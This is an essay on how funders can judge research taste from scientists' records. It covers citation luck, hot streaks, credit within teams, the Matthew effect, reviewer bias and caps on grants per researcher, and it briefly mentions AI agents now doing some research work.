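Here p is luck, drawn from the same distribution for everyone. For a physicist with many papers, the estimate of Q is the geometric mean of her papers' citation counts divided by about 2.5. That divisor is e^0.92, where 0.92 is the average of log p.

Suppose her five papers received 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 citations. Their geometric mean is 10, so her Q is about 4. If luck had brought the last paper 500 citations instead, her average citations per paper would have risen sixfold, but her Q would have risen only from about 4 to about 6.3. In a record of 20 papers, the same tenfold increase for one paper would raise Q by just 12%. Q therefore favors people who do well repeatedly, and it identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or the number of papers did.

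Luck still varies much more than Q. A physicist one standard deviation above the typical Q gets about 1.6 times as many citations for a given project, while a project one standard deviation luckier than usual gets about 2.6 times as many.

### How many papers does it take?

Sinatra and colleagues report that the error in estimating Q falls below 10% after 20 papers. This seems optimistic given the amount of luck in their model. A simple calculation gives a standard error of about 22% after 20 papers, and reducing it to 10% would take more than 90 papers, though they may have defined the error differently.

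They also used physicists' first 20 papers to predict their h-index after 40 papers (a scientist has an h-index of 15 if 15 of her papers have at least 15 citations each). The actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of physicists. If the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate, that share should have been close to 95%. Early records predict later ones, but less reliably than those estimates imply.

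Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the same model to 1.2 million scientists in 14 fields, as well as to film-makers, musicians and authors. They again found that the biggest hit could come at any point in a career. Luck accounted for between 52% (theoretical computer science) and 56% (space science and astronomy) of the variation in the logarithm of papers' impact. The equivalent figure for the 2,887 physicists is about 82%. One possible reason is that the physicists, who all lasted 20 years, are more alike in ability than scientists in general.

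The two estimates have quite different implications for a funder. The table shows the correlation each implies between a scientist's record and a later record of the same length, assuming that Q never changes and each paper's luck is independent.

| Papers in each record | If luck is 82% of the variation | If luck is 54% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
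| 20 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On the less favourable estimate, a researcher whose first five papers put her two standard deviations above average should lose nearly half of that lead in her next five. If the lead were based on 20 papers, she should lose less than a fifth of it. Both columns probably overstate how reliable records are, because real careers don't fit the assumptions very well.

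### Hot streaks

Q might change during a career. Sinatra and colleagues tested this by estimating Q separately from the first and second halves of 823 physicists' papers. For 95% of the physicists, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. This is good evidence against large changes in most careers, but it doesn't rule out moderate ones. With 25 papers in each half, luck alone could make the estimates differ by a factor of 1.7.

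Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* that, among 20,040 scientists, the two most cited papers in a career were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be in a random order. They could reproduce this pattern by assuming that a scientist's typical impact rises for a few years and then falls back.

When they fitted this model to individual careers, 90% of scientists had at least one hot streak, and about two-thirds of those had only one. The median streak lasted 4.8 years. Scientists didn't publish more papers during a streak, but the papers had more impact. A streak could begin anywhere in the sequence of papers, so the biggest hit could still come at any time, as the earlier study had found.

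This is awkward for a funder who chooses people by their recent work. Someone with three brilliant years behind her may be near the end of a streak, and most of a seven-year HHMI term would then come after it. A scientist with a decent record may have her best years ahead. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring streaks leads people to overestimate the first scientist and underestimate the second. They found no way to tell in advance when a streak would start.

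The cause of a hot streak is also unclear. It might be a fruitful collaboration, or a single good idea that takes several papers to work out. In the second case, a funder who sees five hits in a row may credit the scientist with five good choices when she made only one.

Lasting differences in citations might not reflect ability at all. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) starts from a model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references. The original model couldn't explain why some scientists have many highly cited papers, but a modified version can, without assuming any differences in talent. Talent may still matter, but because citation counts can fit models with or without it, the Q model's good fit is weaker evidence for ability than it first appears.

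### Is Q research taste?

Taken literally, the Q model gives taste no role. In the model, scientists pick their projects at random, and Q describes how much they make of them. But the researchers assumed that the choice is random, and their data can't test that assumption.

Suppose one physicist picks ordinary projects and doubles their impact through careful experiments and clear writing. Another picks projects with twice the potential and executes them no better than anyone else. Their papers get the same citations, so they have the same Q in the model. A talent for recruiting students or a post at a famous university could also raise Q. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know how far Q depends on such things, and that the mathematics would be the same if it did. They found that removing any one collaborator made little difference, but that doesn't show who in a team deserves the credit.

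For person-based funding, it matters a lot which of these a high Q reflects. A scientist who executes brilliantly but chooses projects badly would do better with a project grant, because a panel could help with the choice. Freedom is most valuable to scientists whose strength is choosing projects, but funders can't identify them from citations.

Someone could measure taste separately by asking researchers to choose problems and having other people do the work. An easier method is to ask several researchers to judge the same proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton did this in *TASTE* (2026), where ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 AI-written proposals. When two researchers independently compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, about what chance would produce.

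The researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68%, but across all judgements it was still only 49%. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had simply misread the proposal. Other disagreements were closer to what people mean by taste. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

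Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study can't show who was right. A few of the ten may have had much better taste than the others, or the proposals may have been too similar for taste to matter. Either way, a funder in this field who thinks an applicant has good taste may only have found someone who agrees with him.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts how quickly AI systems might automate AI research, includes an estimate of how widely research taste varies. It treats taste as a separate skill from coding, one that covers setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, so that each experiment yields more. The forecasters assume that a researcher about three standard deviations above the median has roughly 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. They say that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and call the rest "intuitive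 guesses". A survey they have used to check how taste is distributed had 12 responses.

In the physics data, a physicist three standard deviations above the typical Q gets about four times as many citations for a given project. The similarity to 3.7 is probably a coincidence, since Q covers execution and reputation as well as taste. If taste accounts for only part of Q, physicists may differ in taste by much less than a factor of four.

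### What a record can justify

One or two papers are weak evidence of lasting ability, so funders who back newcomers have to rely on other signals. Five outstanding papers justify expecting above-average work, but funders should expect later work to fall well short of that standard. A consistently strong record of 20 or more papers is good evidence that the scientist will keep producing well-cited research in similar conditions.

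It helps to look at all of a scientist's papers. The five articles that HHMI asks applicants to choose could all come from one hot streak, and they leave out the disappointing papers.

Reviewers can also detect something that publication records miss. Nintil describes a study by Li and Agha of NIH project grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with a score one standard deviation worse had about 20% fewer citations, and 15% fewer after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicant's publication history. The panels may have noticed a good project or known something about the applicant. But once publications and qualifications were taken into account, their scores didn't help screen out work that few people would cite. Nintil suggests using publication records to draw up a shortlist and human reviewers to choose from it.

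A funder looking for taste needs a longer record than these numbers imply, because several papers often come from one choice of problem. If a physicist's 20 papers came from four projects, and each project succeeded or failed as a whole, her record would be as informative as four independent papers. On the less favourable estimate of luck, its correlation with a similar later record would fall from 0.82 to about 0.47. Good judgement may also go out of date. *Research is exploration*, an online discussion of taste in AI research, suggests that a researcher's rules of thumb become less reliable as the field moves away from the problems she learned them on.

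Few scientists have chosen 20 separate problems by the time a funder considers them. A mid-career scientist who has succeeded with four or five quite different problems has earned several years of freedom, with a serious review at the end, but not a promise of support for life. A younger scientist with one celebrated result has shown much less, no matter how many papers came out of it.

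## Whose taste is it when a team or a laboratory does the work?

A biologist with 20 strong papers almost certainly wrote them with other people. On one of them, the head of her laboratory may have chosen the problem, while a postdoctoral researcher spent two years getting the experiment to work and the university paid for the microscope. Every author lists the paper on their CV. A funder looking for research taste wants to know who chose the problem, but citations are counted for the paper as a whole. Even the Q factor gives each author full credit for every joint paper.

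### Author order and contribution statements

In the life sciences, the order of names on a paper gives some information about who did what. The person who did most of the experiments, often a student or postdoctoral researcher, usually comes first. The head of the laboratory, who supervised the work and found the money, comes last, and people who helped with smaller parts go in the middle. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, used this convention to identify eminent scientists' former trainees by looking for papers on which a recent graduate came first and the eminent scientist last. They also assumed that coauthors who only appeared in the middle had the least personal contact with the eminent scientist.

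Author order distinguishes the person who did the work from the person who supervised it, but either could have had the idea. A first author may have brought the problem with her or picked it from her supervisor's list. HHMI partly avoids this difficulty by waiting until candidates have run their own laboratories for years.

Author lists are even harder to interpret in machine learning. Many papers put the lead researcher first and the most senior one last, but a company paper can have dozens or even hundreds of authors, and some teams list people alphabetically or mark several as equal contributors. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to a note on its first page, the eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. The note also credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing the central idea of replacing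 the recurrent networks then in use with self-attention. His name comes fourth, where a biologist would expect a minor contributor.

Notes like this are called contribution statements, and many journals now require them in a standard form. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of ophthalmology manuscripts by Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, lists two people under "Conceptualization" and six under "Investigation". Two of those six also did the software and the formal analysis. A funder looking for taste would start with the two people under "Conceptualization". But the statement doesn't show which of them proposed the study, what else they considered, or whether the question changed once their colleagues had analysed the data.

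Authors also write these statements themselves, and senior authors probably have the most say. If funders began to reward people for "Conceptualization", more people would claim it. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* raises a similar worry that, if funders limit how many grants one scientist can lead, laboratories might name junior colleagues as principal investigators on projects they don't really lead.

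The same essay cites research finding that people who finish a PhD when teams in their field are larger have worse career prospects, because academic rewards still go mostly to individuals. Person-based funding may add to this problem, since it gives one member of a team the freedom that the whole team's work helped her earn.

### Following people who change teams

Statisticians can partly separate people's contributions if the people work in different combinations. Suppose papers by Ana and Ben score 10 on average, papers by Ana and Carla score 8, and papers by Ben and Carla score 6. If each person's contribution is constant and contributions simply add up, there is only one solution:

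Ana = 6, Ben = 4, Carla = 2

If Ana and Ben had only ever worked with each other, we would know only that their contributions added up to 10. Ana might have contributed 6 of that, or 1.

The calculation also assumes that people don't choose partners according to how promising a project is. If Ana saves her best ideas for her work with Ben, half of the extra value will wrongly count as his.

Economists use the same approach to separate scientists from their employers. Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, followed nearly 40,000 life scientists who changed institutions. They attribute 50 to 60% of the gap in average output between institutions to the institutions themselves, so a scientist who moves somewhere with 20% higher average output should expect her own to rise by about 10 to 12%. People who move to less productive places lose output in much the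 same way, which suggests that scientists can't take an institution's advantages with them.

Their abstract describes this as 50 to 60% of the variation in a scientist's output, but the method explains only differences between institutions' averages, and most of the differences between scientists may lie within institutions. Suppose researchers at one university average 10 papers and those at another average 12, but individuals at both range from 1 to 50. Moving to the more productive university would bring a typical researcher about one extra paper, and a colleague there could still publish ten times as much as she does.

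This may help explain why studies of inventors seem to reach the opposite conclusion. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2021) estimates that inventors' own abilities are 5 to 10 times as important as their firms' capabilities in explaining why some inventors produce more than others. The estimate concerns differences between individuals, and patents may also depend less on the employer than life-science papers do.

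Comparisons of scientists who change institutions share a weakness with difference-in-differences. If strong universities hire scientists who are already improving, the improvement will look like a benefit of the new job. Chandra and Xu's model also assumes that a good institution raises everyone's output by the same percentage.

The estimates have also changed between drafts. In *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery* (2024), Chandra and Xu attributed 40 to 50% of the gap to institutions, and 20 to 25% of that institutional effect to star researchers. They now attribute around two-thirds of the institutional effect to stars. The finding that institutions matter looks much more secure than any estimate of how much of their effect comes from stars.

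*Where Discovery Happens* (2025), an earlier version of the current paper, suggests how funders might use its results. It calculates that if two scientists are equally productive, but one works at an institution with twice the average output, a funder could get over 50% more research by choosing the one at the stronger institution. That makes sense if "equally productive" means equally able. But if it means that the two have identical records, the scientist at the weaker institution has produced as much with less help from her institution. By the paper's estimates, her personal contribution is roughly 40 to 50% larger, so a funder looking for taste should prefer her.

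Even a perfect estimate of a scientist's personal contribution would combine her taste with her skill at running experiments and anything else she takes from job to job. That includes her reputation, a famous mentor's recommendations and sometimes her best postdoctoral researchers.

### Why a strong researcher can look ordinary

Ana, Ben and Carla's scores were easy to work out because their contributions added up. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, allowed for other possibilities. They studied 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents, and used people's work in different teams to give each person an index of citation impact. They then modelled a team's impact as a generalised mean of its members' indices:

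team impact = b × [(a₁^r + a₂^r + … + aₙ^r) / n]^(1/r)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the members' indices and b is the benefit of working in a team of n people. When r is 1, the part after b is the ordinary average. A large positive r makes the team nearly as good as its best member, and a large negative r makes it nearly as bad as its worst.

In most fields the best fit was close to r = −1, which gives the harmonic mean. For two people rated 1 and 9, the ordinary average is 5, but the harmonic mean is much lower:

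2 / (1/1 + 1/9) = 1.8

For a pair rated 9 and 1, doubling the stronger person's rating would raise their combined rating only to about 1.9, while doubling the weaker person's would raise it to about 3.3. Teams still had more impact than people working alone, but the advantage shrank as the gap between members grew.

We should expect this if a good problem is worth little to a team that can't solve it. It might also arise because strong scientists give their less ambitious projects to weaker partners. We can't tell these explanations apart using citations.

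Either way, a gifted researcher who works mostly with beginners may have a poor record. This is also hard to correct for. Suppose a joint paper scores 1.8 and we know that the junior author rates 1. Ignoring the team benefit, the harmonic mean implies that her senior partner rates 9, while the ordinary average implies 2.6. If the junior author really rates 1.1, the harmonic estimate falls from 9 to about 5. A small mistake about one person can nearly halve the estimate for the other, so work done alone or with equals is much better evidence.

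### What colleagues lose when a researcher dies

People usually choose when to end a collaboration, which makes it hard to tell what each person contributed. A sudden death ends it for reasons unrelated to the work. Azoulay and colleagues identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57, and followed 5,267 of their coauthors at US medical schools. They compared these coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators were still alive.

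The coauthors' output, weighted by the citation rates of the journals they published in, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. The decline took three or four years to become clear. Their output of papers written without the star also fell, so they had lost more than a partner for joint projects.

The losses were larger among people who worked on similar topics to the star, and among coauthors of the most cited stars. Coauthors of stars with ties to NIH's review panels did not suffer most, which is evidence against the idea that eminent scientists mainly helped their colleagues get grants. The economists conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. Some of those ideas were presumably about which problems deserved attention, so the coauthors' records had partly reflected the star's taste.

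Coauthors lost only 5 to 8% of their output after a star died, but their ties to the star were mostly loose. The average coauthor had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last of them about nine years before the death. The study also left out students and postdoctoral researchers still in training, who probably depend more on a senior scientist for their research problems.

Among inventors, the losses had more to do with partnership. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied the co-inventors of 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors earned about 4% less than comparable inventors, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was about 15% lower. The loss was greatest in close partnerships, and most of it came from patents the two would have produced together. The economists found that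 partnerships became more valuable as people gained experience working together, and were not simply good matches from the start.

Some of an inventor's record therefore belongs to a partnership rather than to either person alone. If a funder gives one partner the freedom to leave and she takes it, she may do worse work even though her judgement hasn't changed.

Star status isn't a reliable guide to who supplies the unusual ideas, either. *Two sides of the same coin*, a study of patents, linked star inventors to higher impact but lower technological novelty. The stars didn't necessarily make the work less novel, since companies may assign them to established products.

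Papers without a senior colleague's name can also depend on that colleague's grants. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (Sattari, Bae and colleagues, 2022) used payroll records from 72 university campuses to identify everyone employed on NIH grants. An extra $100,000 for a laboratory was associated with about 0.8 more papers by the people who worked there. Only about 0.12 more papers acknowledged the grants, and the largest increase was in papers that the head of the laboratory hadn't co-authored. NIH may have given more money to laboratories that were about to improve anyway. Still, a funder can't assume that a young scientist did her work without her old laboratory's support just because her supervisor's name isn't on the papers.

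### Mentors, companies and AI agents

Alignment research has all of these problems, and its researchers often have shorter records to judge. Many newcomers produce their first paper in a few months under an experienced mentor, who often proposes the problem or narrows it down. If the paper is good, it may show that the mentor has taste and the trainee can execute. But the trainee may have brought the idea while the mentor lent a name and some advice, and a reader couldn't tell which from the paper alone.

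Researchers at AI companies have a different advantage. They can study models that outsiders can't access, with far more computing power than most independent researchers can afford. Only they can investigate some questions, so even a fairly obvious experiment may produce an important result. Their employers may also have chosen the question. Chandra and Xu's results suggest that a researcher who leaves such a place should expect to lose part of the advantage, though it would be risky to apply a figure from life-science institutions to AI companies. Too few alignment researchers change jobs for anyone to estimate a precise figure for their field.

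AI agents now also do some of the work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", according to its own measurements. The system carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the company's research priorities.

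If that division of labour lasts, taste may become easier to see. A researcher with good judgement and no staff could have agents run her experiments, and her results would depend less on whether she could hire a team. But the companies that build the best agents may get to use them first, which would give their employees another advantage.

Agents can also suggest problems. AI wrote the proposals in Baig, Joren and Benton's study, in which the ten AI safety researchers agreed so little about which were best. Someone who reads 50 such proposals and finds the one worth pursuing has shown taste, but might publish the same paper as someone who accepted the first suggestion. Journals generally don't accept AI systems as authors, so the list of names won't help a funder tell the two people apart.

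### What a funder could ask for

A funder can learn more about how a team chose its projects by asking an applicant, for a few of them, who proposed the question, what else the team considered, and which option she argued for at the time. A proposal or research log dated before the results came in is much better evidence than her memory, since people easily come to believe that they had always backed the winning idea.

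Disagreements are especially useful. If she wanted to drop a line of research that her team continued for another year without success, that is evidence of her judgement that may not appear in any paper. The funder should also ask about times when the team was right and she was wrong.

Her coauthors could answer the same questions separately. Warren Weaver's complaint about letters of recommendation applies to their answers too, because a mentor who wants a former trainee to get funding has reason to overstate her part in the idea. The mentor would find it harder to exaggerate when answering a specific question, such as what the project would have looked like without her. A junior coauthor may know more about the daily decisions than the mentor does.

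Work from more than one setting also helps to show a researcher's own taste. A project she chose after leaving her mentor is better evidence than another paper from the same group, particularly if she had ordinary equipment and no private models. If the work relied on AI agents, she could share her original instructions and some of the suggestions she rejected.

These checks might take a day or more per applicant, which is reasonable for five years of support but not for a small grant. Company researchers often can't share internal documents, so a funder may have to rely on former colleagues, which is easier when it already knows them. If the answers suggest that two people did their best work because they worked together, the funder could support both.

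## How far do status and connections decide who is funded?

A funder who can't tell which member of a team chose its research problems is likely to rely on reputation, which reflects status as well as taste.

Robert Merton, an American sociologist, named the problem in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which drew on interviews with Nobel laureates. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have plenty receive more and those who have little lose even that. Merton argued that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for equally good contributions, and that people tend to remember a joint paper as the work of its most famous author. He thought the effect was unfair to individuals but useful to science as a whole, because nobody can read everything and a familiar name is a quick guide. *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among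 elite scientists* describes the drawback as unequal recognition for papers of equal merit.

A panel that favours a scientist with several prizes because such scientists have usually done good work is using reputation as fair evidence, even though she already has plenty of money. The Matthew effect begins when panels give reputation more weight than it deserves as a predictor of good work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* accepts that better researchers should win more grants, but warns that each grant can make the next one easier to win, until the gap in funding exceeds the gap in quality. Unequal funding alone doesn't show whether panels are weighing reputation fairly or too heavily. According to figures on Nintil, 10% of principal investigators in the US get 40% of the funding, which could be too much or too little depending on how unequal their abilities are.

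### What a reputation of 3 is worth

A simple model shows how far a funder can go wrong. Suppose a researcher's reputation is the sum of three things:

reputation = taste + standing + noise

Suppose a researcher's reputation is the sum of her taste, her standing and noise, where noise covers lucky results and misleading gossip. The three are independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so each accounts for a third of the variation in reputation. If her reputation is 3, we should expect her taste to be 3 × 1/3 = 1. A funder who overlooks standing thinks reputation consists only of taste and noise, so he attributes half of it to taste and expects 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

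If he ranks everyone by reputation alone, this mistake doesn't change the order. It matters when he compares a famous candidate with someone he judges on other evidence. Suppose an unknown researcher's unpublished work leads him to estimate her taste at 1.2. He should prefer her to a famous candidate with a reputation of 3, but he will choose the famous candidate.

A funder who knows a candidate's standing can subtract it:

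expected taste = (reputation − standing) / 2

A candidate with a reputation of 3, of which 2 comes from a famous laboratory, has an expected taste of 0.5. A candidate with a reputation of 2 and average standing has an expected taste of 1, so she is the better choice. If a funder picks the top tenth of a large field by reputation, the grantees will average about 1.0 above the mean in both taste and standing. If he corrected for standing before choosing, their average taste would be about 1.2 above the mean.

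An award also affects the next competition. If it adds 1 to the standing of the researcher with a reputation of 3, her reputation rises to 4 but her taste stays the same. The funder who overlooks standing now expects her taste to be 2, when he should still expect 1.

In reality, taste and standing aren't independent, because good choices help people win prizes and good jobs. But a correlation of 0.5 between them raises the expected taste of someone with a reputation of 3 only from 1 to about 1.1. The harder problem is that nobody can measure standing directly. Researchers who study the Matthew effect therefore look for cases where someone's standing changes while the work stays the same.

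### The same work under a different name

In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) measured how the status of an HHMI appointment affects citations to papers the investigator had already published. They matched these papers with similar ones by other scientists and checked whether citations to the two sets diverged after the appointment.

The HHMI papers gained citations, but the gain was small and brief. It was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had relatively low status before the appointment. We should expect this if people rely on status mainly when they have little other information. But scientists who win HHMI appointments are usually well known in their fields already, so the award may not have changed their status very much.

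A much bigger difference in standing had a much bigger effect in an experiment by Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), *Nobel and novice*. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance manuscript that a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher had written together. Some reviewers saw only the laureate's name, some saw only the junior author's, and some saw no name. The share who recommended rejection was:

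- 23% with the laureate's name
- 48% with no name
- 65% with the junior author's name

People were also more willing to review the paper when they saw the laureate's name.

Some of this gap might be reasonable, since a reviewer who can't check every step of an argument has some grounds for trusting a laureate more than a newcomer. But these reviewers had the whole manuscript, and it is hard to see why the author's name should still change their recommendations so often. The experiment used only one manuscript and compared authors about as far apart in fame as economists can be, so the usual effect is probably smaller. It is still the more relevant result for a funder choosing among people with short records, because such a funder has less to read than Huber's reviewers did and more reason to be swayed by a name.

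### Does one grant lead to the next?

Prizes and grants also appear on CVs, where later panels may treat them as signs of merit. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants who narrowly won early-career grants from NWO, the Dutch research council, with those who narrowly missed out. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding as those who missed out. By the start of 2018, they were also 50% more likely to be professors (Bol, *Inequality in science funding*, 2018).

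The researchers found no evidence that the winners did better in later competitions because of anything the first grant had helped them achieve. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for fewer grants, so even if later panels were impressed by the earlier award, that can't explain the whole gap.

RoRI's large study of grant applications suggests that early winners' later success owes more to applying again than to favouritism. Of the people who won early-career funding, 26% later won a larger or more senior grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who missed out. Most of this gap arose because winners and losers already differed. Among borderline applicants, the figures were 20% and 18%, and the analysts estimate a roughly 91% chance that the early grant had any positive effect. They also estimate that an average early winner had a 36% chance of applying again within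 five years, compared with 29% for an average loser. Winning didn't improve later review scores.

This is reassuring about reviewers, but less so about the system. If good researchers stop applying after an unlucky rejection, a funder who looks only at current applicants will never notice them. RoRI also tracked people only within each funder, so it would miss a rejected applicant who later won money elsewhere.

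Scientists who narrowly win a grant get more funding afterwards, but they don't seem to do better work than those who narrowly miss. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won NIH R01 grants between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed. The two groups had similar publications, citations, institutions and experience beforehand. Over the next five years, the near-miss group received about $290,000 less per person from NIH. Near-miss scientists who stayed in the NIH system still published as many papers as the winners, and 16.1% of their papers reached the top 5% by citations, compared with 13.3% for the winners.

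A near miss also raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues removed some of the least successful winners until the same share remained in each group, and the near-miss group was still ahead. They concluded that rejection had probably made some people better. But RoRI suspects that rejected scientists mostly come back when their work is going well, and the adjustment would not fully correct for that.

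Rejection may have done little for the near-miss applicants as a group once those who left are counted, even though those who stayed look impressive. As a rough calculation, suppose 75 of every 100 winners stayed in the system and 62 of every 100 near-miss applicants did. If the near-miss applicants who stayed produced 21% more highly cited papers per person than the winners who stayed, the two original groups would produce almost the same number, since 62 × 1.21 is about 75.

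Under either explanation, narrowly winning a grant was not a sign of greater ability. A later funder who treats an early grant as proof of talent will sometimes reward people who were lucky in their reviewers. Bol suggests that funders reconsider whether to count earlier grants as a mark of quality, and encourage people who just missed out to apply again.

Early grants may matter more for people whom others tend to overlook. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, which studied British applicants, found that a grant led to more research income later but generally to no other difference in academic output. Women who won grants, however, improved their citations and influence compared with women who didn't. We can't tell from citations whether the grant helped these women do better research or persuaded colleagues to take their existing work more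 seriously.

### Reviewers who know the applicant's work

Connections raise a different problem from fame. A reviewer whose work is close to an applicant's may favor her because he wants the field to get more money or because he likes her. But he may also know which of her results other laboratories could repeat, and a funder that excludes him to avoid bias loses that knowledge.

Danielle Li measured both effects in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), using more than 90,000 NIH applications. She treated reviewers as close to an applicant's work if they had previously cited it. Permanent members of NIH's review panels have more influence than temporary ones, so Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members. Applicants of similar quality should do equally well unless having a close and influential reviewer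 helps.

Li found that NIH applicants with more permanent committee members close to their work were more likely to win funding than equally good applicants with fewer. But the close reviewers were also better at distinguishing strong proposals from weak ones. Li judged quality by the citations to related research, including research by applicants who didn't win. She found that the gain from better information slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so using only reviewers far from an applicant's work might lower the quality of what NIH funds.

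Suppose, in the model, that a stranger's opinion of a candidate contains noise with a variance of 1, while a close colleague's contains noise with a variance of 0.25 plus a personal bias with a variance of 0.5. The colleague's opinion is the better guide because its errors have a total variance of 0.75. If the bias had a variance of 1, that total would be 1.25 and the stranger's opinion would be better.

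Li's result gives some support to Warren Weaver's habit of asking many scientists about a candidate over several years, because he could learn from people who knew the candidate while depending less on any one friendship. It gives less support to a funder who asks two friends. Li's close reviewers read a detailed proposal and sat on panels with other members, whereas someone who chooses people through private conversations has fewer checks on his bias, which could easily outweigh what he learns. He also tends not to hear about good researchers whom none of his contacts know, and Li's study can't measure that effect because it compared only people who applied.

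### Judging the scientist instead of the science

Canada's main health research funder, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), split its main grant competition into two schemes. It asked reviewers to focus on the proposed science for Project Grants and on the calibre of the scientist for Foundation Grants.

Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues (2019), in *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?*, analysed 23,918 applications from 7,093 scientists between 2011 and 2016. After adjusting for age and area of research, they found that men were 0.9 percentage points more likely than women to succeed under both the older schemes and Project Grants, but 4.0 points more likely under Foundation Grants. Four points is a large difference, since only about 16% of applications succeeded overall.

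Reviewers may have judged women's careers more harshly than similar careers by men. Or they may have judged the CVs consistently, but the CVs reflected years of women receiving less money, credit or help. Either way, assessing the person gave standing more room to affect the decision. The researchers couldn't assign people to schemes at random, so applicants for the two new schemes may have differed in ways that age and field don't capture.

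Person-based funding doesn't have to favour men, as HHMI's appointments in the 1990s showed. But a funder that moves from judging proposals to judging people should expect any unfairness that shaped those people's records to affect its own choices, and should check for this from the first round.

### Hiding names at the first stage

One way to reduce the influence of status is to hide who the applicant is. The Coalition for the Life Sciences' *Optimizing NIH* (2025) proposes that NIH test a two-stage review. Applicants would first submit one page describing their aims, without identifying themselves or their institution. About half would go on to a second stage, where reviewers would see a full proposal and the applicant's name. The group, which includes two former directors of NIH, thinks panels favour safe proposals from established researchers at prestigious institutions. It says other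 funders report good results from the method, but it gives no figures.

Huber's experiment suggests that hiding names would help newcomers, since reviewers were less likely to reject the manuscript when it had no name on it than when it had the junior author's. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers on peer review outcomes*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) had reviewers score 1,200 NIH applications in their usual form and with identifying details removed. In the usual form, white scientists' applications scored better than Black scientists'. Redaction cut the gap by about half, but only by lowering the white scientists' scores, while the Black scientists' scores stayed the same. Redaction may have removed the benefit of the white scientists' reputations, or it may have spoiled carefully written proposals. Reviewers could also still sometimes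 guess who an applicant was.

A funder who wants to choose people can't hide them throughout. But he could ask candidates for an anonymous page on which problems they would work on and why, and have reviewers score it before they see any names. In the model, suppose the score equals taste plus new noise with a variance of 1. The best estimate of taste is then

0.4 × anonymous score + 0.2 × reputation

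The page should get twice as much weight as reputation because status doesn't bias it. Reputation alone explains a third of the variation in taste, and reputation and the page together explain 60%.

That assumes the page is fairly informative, which may be too generous given how little the ten AI safety researchers agreed about proposals. A page also favours people who write well, and it can't show whether someone would drop a bad idea after six months. If several reviewers score the same pages and disagree widely, the funder should give the scores much less weight and could draw lots among the acceptable candidates, which at least wouldn't favour those with connections.

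### Limiting how much one person can hold

Funders can also leave their judgements alone and limit how much anyone gains from them. NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) asked for comments on a cap of two, three or four research project grants per principal investigator. It estimates the effects as follows:

| Maximum grants per person | Money freed | Share of project grant funds | Extra grants for other researchers |
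|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| 2 | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 |

In 2025, 10.7% of principal investigators had at least three grants, 3.6% had at least four and 1.2% had at least five. According to The Scientist, NIH already considers an investigator's existing funding when it makes new awards. A cap would leave it much less discretion.

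The main argument for a cap is that extra grants to the same person seem to produce less and less. Parhizkari and Ghiasi (2026), in *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects*, cite Canadian research in which highly funded scientists did not significantly outperform their peers. They also cite an American analysis by Wahls, in which less prestigious institutions produced 65% more publications per dollar than prestigious ones. Panels may be overpaying for prestige, or prestigious institutions may do more research that is expensive for good reasons.

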